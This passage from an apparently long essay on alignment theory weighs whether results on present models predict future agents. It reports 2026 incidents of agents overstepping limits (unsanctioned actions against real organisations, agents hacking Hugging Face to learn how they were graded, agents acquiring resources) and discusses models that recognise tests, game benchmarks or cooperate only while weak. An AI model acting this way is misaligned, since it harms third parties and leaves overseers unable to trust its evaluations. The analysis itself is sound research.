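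Several other mechanisms could explain the result. A commenter pointed out that even a crude search through any sufficiently expressive space of patterns would favour simple ones, because simple patterns occupy more of the space. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* connects learning from a prompt with a general preference for simple explanations, which would also help with these sequences. Copying is an even simpler possibility. Short random programs often print loops, and the induction circuit that language models develop would continue a loop without anything like a search over programs. A baseline that only detected repetitions would have made the test much more demanding.

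In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) trained transformers on about 20 million sequences, made by passing random characters repeatedly through small neural networks with random weights. This computation gives the random characters structure that a model can learn. Without any training on real data, the transformers predicted Wikipedia, German prose and computer code better than a Markov model fitted to the same few hundred characters of context, and larger transformers did better. When Bloem then trained a pretrained model on real text or code, it reached a given performance about a million examples sooner than a model trained from scratch, though both ended at a similar level.

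This is good evidence that artificial structure transfers to real data, but weaker evidence about Solomonoff induction. The transformers lost to the Markov model on most of the artificial tests, and they couldn't repeat six bits in reverse order, which a universal predictor should manage easily. Bloem admits that "universal" is a slight overstatement. The random-program generator is closer to Solomonoff's scheme than the random neural networks are, but it was a worse source of training data, possibly because the networks ran faster on the available hardware. The experiment also can't show that training on text makes a model universal, since it tested the reverse.

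Even a close approximation to universal prediction might not support the conclusions people want to draw. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, notes that existing accounts don't establish how close any deployed model is, and builds on a proof by Li and Teng that a small average error can be concentrated in particular environments. For an environment whose shortest description takes *K* bits, the bound on error includes a term proportional to the average error times 2*ᴷ*. With an average error of 0.001 bits and *K* = 20, that term is about 1,000, so over a few hundred predictions the bound rules nothing out. Suwandi shows that the problem can get worse for an agent that acts, because its training data may contain few examples of some actions, and a planner tends to choose the actions whose results its model overestimates.

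None of this has yet changed the theory, to which, as Wyeth admits, the evidence is only loosely tied.

### How much each prediction risked

A risky prediction is one that would probably have failed if the theory were wrong. By that standard, belief geometry is the best of the three cases, and its later results are its best. The rate at which attention decays and the choice between ten and 242 dimensions both involve numbers fixed by the data-generating process. These predictions are riskier than singular learning theory's predicted switch between polygons, which depended on a constant that nobody could calculate. Belief geometry is also the only case of the three where measurements on trained networks have changed what theorists say.

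Wyeth's forecast was the next riskiest, because it concerned models that nobody had trained for the task and it could have failed. It ranks low for precision. The world-model theorem is precise, but its experiment was unlikely to contradict it. Unfortunately, of the theories tested in these cases, only this theorem concerns goals and competence.

Richens and colleagues' procedure could support a much riskier test. Researchers could take an agent that has no explicit model of its environment, use either-or goals to extract one, and predict from the extracted model's errors which unfamiliar goals the agent will fail at. Those predictions should beat ones based on the agent's past success at similar goals if the agent relies on something like a model, but not if it relies on a collection of habits, as Brooks would expect.

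## Whether results on present models carry over to future agents

Like every experiment described so far, that test would study agents much weaker than the ones alignment theory is for, so even a clear result would be about those weaker agents. This gap is part of why Altair is reluctant to experiment. In August 2025 he pointed out that powerful agents don't exist and would be far too dangerous to create for study, and that current models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He does think experiments are useful in other branches of AI safety, where researchers ask how existing models work and in what ways they are dangerous.

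### Humans and current models as partial examples

Altair's anonymous critic replied that scientists often study things nobody has yet produced, such as room-temperature superconductors, which would carry current without resistance. The critic also suspected Altair of sorting systems into smart agents, which the theory covers, and dumb systems, which it doesn't. If a theory implies nothing about people or language models, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful systems, which matter most for safety.

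Superconductors support this reply better than the critic noticed, because physicists can measure colder ones, but they also show its limits. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity in ordinary metals by showing how vibrations of the crystal can bind electrons into pairs. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that superconducts at a higher temperature than any material known at the time. Physicists spent decades arguing about what binds its electrons, since vibrations alone don't seem to be enough. Measurements on metals had tested the 1957 theory thoroughly, but only for materials like those metals.

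Partial examples provide a better test if a theory covers degrees of agency. The theorem about world models covers them, because its error bound depends on the length of the goals an agent can manage. For a perfect agent and an event with a probability of 0.3, the bound falls from about 0.2 with 11-step goals to 0.02 with 1,001-step goals. Researchers can check the start of this trend on weak agents, and the theorem implies that it continues for strong ones. Bagiński first pictured a similar test for agent foundations, in which theorists would prove something surprising about a class of agents that includes humans, then check it on humans. Altair's post persuaded him that such tests might not be necessary, but they would still be worth running wherever a theorem makes them possible.

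### What agents did in 2026

Sixteen months later, half of Altair's premise still holds, since nobody has built a powerful agent, by which he means one that is fatally dangerous by default. But it is now hard to claim that current models don't display the phenomenon at all, because they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents can recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code, including some that would take people weeks.

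Agents have also gone well beyond their instructions. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe a larger incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, add that groups of agents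 acquired resources, put pressure on one another and chose leaders.

Altair's example of something a theory should predict was instrumental convergence. Agents that seek internet access and information about their grading look like a small case of it, since both would be useful for many goals. A sceptic could answer that the models were only doing the kind of thing training had rewarded. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes its incidents partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which fits either explanation.

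A theory of agency ought to help tell those descriptions apart. A theorist could start with the 43 runs, since the same model took such actions in only some of them, nine in all. A good definition of goal pursuit should imply something about which runs those were.

### Wentworth and the choice of test bed

Wentworth has a different worry about experiments on current models. In late 2024 a reader suggested to him that the hard part of his programme would be getting good results on neural networks. He replied that he tends to worry more that findings on today's networks won't generalise to tomorrow's, even if nobody invents a design as important as the transformer. His main example was a move from a model that continues a text to a much larger one that in effect simulates a society of people talking to each other. A finding about how the network chooses words might still be true of the larger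 model, but it would be much less relevant because the words would have a different relation to what the system does in the world.

The OpenAI incident resembles this example, except that the society consisted of many agents instead of one model's simulation. Suppose researchers find that a single agent proposes something harmful once in 1,000 tasks. If 500 agents each work independently on one task, at least one will do so about 39 per cent of the time, and the others may then take up its proposal. The finding about single agents remains correct, but predicting the group's behaviour also requires knowing how agents respond to each other.

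Wentworth concludes that work will stay relevant only if it draws on evidence from outside current AI. This helps explain his interest in gases and fluids, which don't change when engineers adopt a new kind of network.

When he does study networks, he prefers image generators. He says interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, are making a mistake by focusing on language models. He wants to know which patterns in the physical world a network represents, and words are already human summaries of that world. A researcher who finds a statistical relation between the words "human" and "dog" inside a language model still has to work out how that relation applies to actual humans and dogs. An image generator starts from pixels, so a researcher has to understand how it builds up a dog before studying how it relates dogs to people.

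Several interpretability researchers disagreed. One called images a mess because each is a grid of colour values showing a three-dimensional scene from a single angle, whereas text maps much more naturally onto concepts people understand. Wentworth answered that the step from raw data to concepts may be the main thing to explain, and that people have already done this step in text. Another researcher said the field is still asking basic questions and isn't yet trying to find out whether an AI will kill anyone. Examples were why networks become modular, and whether the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a network made of independent circuits is the sum of the circuits' LLCs. The researcher expected the answers to these questions to be much the same for any realistic data. Wentworth agreed with this description of the field but said it was the problem, since researchers could study the inside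 of a network indefinitely without connecting it to anything outside.

The participants also disagreed about how a model's size affects interpretability. One had heard that interpretability methods work better on larger and smarter language models, while another would have bet weakly that larger models are harder to interpret. A third thought the answer mattered little when choosing which models to test on, and argued by analogy that people who design climbing equipment for large cliffs should test it on large cliffs, even if they never reach the top.

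### How far a derivation reaches

The pendulum suggests that these disputes can be judged by checking what a result's derivation assumes. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, the formula 2π√(*L*/*g*) gives a one-metre pendulum a full swing of 4.9 seconds. People can trust that figure without testing it there, because gravity enters the derivation only through *g*. But the derivation also assumes a small angle. If someone replaces the string with a light rigid rod and releases the weight from the horizontal, a full swing takes about 18 per cent longer than the formula implies. Measuring small swings would not reveal this error, however many measurements were made, but anyone who reads the derivation can see that the formula might fail at large angles.

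A result derived from a set of premises generally carries over to a new system that meets them all. If the system fails a premise, the result may still hold, but researchers will need new evidence for it. A pattern that has been observed but not derived may also carry over, but nobody can say how far.

The results from earlier sections do unevenly by this standard:

- **World models:** Agents meet the requirement of competence at long goals better as they improve, but the odds of each outcome won't stay fixed if other agents learn and respond.
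- **Natural latents:** The translation theorem's premise of identical predictions becomes less realistic as AI improves.
- **Belief states:** The theorem about optimal prediction covers future networks too, but the linear arrangement of beliefs was a guess about training, with no derivation to carry it over.

The criterion also suggests that Wentworth and the interpretability researchers are each right about their own questions. An explanation of why networks become modular may not depend on what the data depict, in which case it should hold for both text and images. Natural latents are defined over parts of a system, and a patch of an image corresponds to a region of the physical world much more directly than a run of words does. However, the agents that caused the trouble in 2026 were built on language models, and an image generator doesn't pursue goals or act on anything. Wentworth's results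 would therefore have to carry over from image generators to agents built on language models, as well as from present systems to future ones.

### Singular learning theory and agents that choose their data

The derivation of Watanabe's free energy formula doesn't limit the size or ability of the network, which is a strength by this criterion. But it does assume that the data come independently from a fixed distribution. A language model that learns from a fixed collection of text roughly meets this assumption, while an agent that decides what to learn from does not. In a footnote to his comment on the 2025 version of *The Plan*, Bushnaq expects this to add a further complication once agents are free and intelligent enough to pick their own learning curricula.

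A calculation shows how much the premise matters. Suppose solution B's LLC is 5 higher than solution A's, and its loss is 0.5 lower in unusual situations and the same elsewhere. If a tenth of the data come from unusual situations, B's average loss is 0.05 lower, and with equal constants the formula predicts a switch from A to B at about 650 data points. If the agent mostly avoids those situations and only one data point in a thousand comes from them, the switch comes at about 117,000. If it avoids them altogether, it never switches and keeps whatever flaw they would have corrected.

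The formula can't give the proportion, because that depends on what the agent does, which depends on the solution it has learned so far. Elliott and colleagues extended the mathematics to agents that learn from rewards, but in their experiment they still decided how often the cheese would be in the corner.

SLT also has no definition of a goal. Two networks could behave identically throughout training, one because it aims to help its users and the other because it aims to win their approval. Their losses would be equal, so if someone could identify both solutions and measure their LLCs, SLT would suggest which one training favours, as it did for the two bracket rules in Wang and Murfet's experiment. But identifying them requires a definition of what makes a solution count as having one aim or the other. SLT may help to explain how an agent acquired its goals, but that definition would first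 have to come from another theory.

### A safety judgement that depends on weakness

AI companies already have to decide how far the good behaviour of present models can reassure them about later ones. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed the risk that misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and gave several reasons to doubt that they had severe undetected misalignment, including its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, the company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

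In October, METR published a review of this part of the assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

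By the criterion above, this agreement offers little reassurance about the next generation of models, because it relies on limited capabilities, a premise that a more capable system fails by definition. Anthropic's appeal to earlier models is based only on the expectation that the next model will resemble the last, not on a derivation, and the company itself lists sudden changes with scale among the limits of its argument. METR had based its agreement about Claude Opus 4 on much the same reasons a year before, citing the model's limited capabilities and experience with earlier models in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A further year of testing had apparently not produced a reason that would hold for a system too capable to contain.

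Good behaviour by a weak agent is little evidence of how a capable one would behave, because rival theories of capable agents imply it equally. One theory is that training makes agents want what their designers want. Another is that trained agents want something else but cooperate while they are too weak to gain by doing otherwise. The theories differ about what an agent does when it could get away with disobedience, and the models METR reviewed probably could not have got away with anything catastrophic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) judged most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. These views are consistent because the first concerns models in conditions where the theories mostly agree.

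The tests may also miss misalignment that is already there. In its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, since models that recognise a test may behave better during it. Suppose a test clears every safe model and half of the misaligned ones. A clean result then doubles the odds that a model is safe. If instead nine in ten misaligned models recognise the test and pass, a clean result raises the odds by only about 11 per cent. Repeating the test would add little evidence, because a model that recognised it once would probably do so again. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the related possibility that training simply taught the models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks.

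Some researchers think this reasoning is too lenient on pessimistic theories. Older arguments for danger seemed to imply that getting an AI to do what people intend, instead of what they literally ask, would take a lot of work. Fairly simple training on human feedback then produced models that usually do what people intend, which should count against any theory that implied otherwise. One defender answered that he had always expected AI to look good until it became dangerous, so both sides had made the same short-term predictions. Another commenter argued that rejecting the theory on this evidence would be like rejecting a theory of Go because of a move in chess.

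The comparison with Go is fair only if theorists apply it to the models' failures as well as their good behaviour. If a theory implies nothing about present models, the incidents of 2026 can't support it, just as good behaviour can't weaken it. Theorists who count those incidents in their favour should also count the many ordinary tasks on which the models did what people wanted.

Researchers could learn more by varying the conditions that the theories disagree about. They could train some models to have a hidden aim, give them what looks like a chance to pursue it undetected, and measure how often the alignment tests catch them. This would show how well the tests work, but only for the kinds of misalignment researchers know how to create. Researchers would still need a theory to identify which measurement on a weak agent predicts the behaviour of a strong one, as the reproduction factor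 measured in Fermi's small piles predicted whether a larger pile would sustain a chain reaction.

METR had access to extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The best task-based tests of that ability had saturated, so Anthropic was losing its means of checking that capabilities were still limited.
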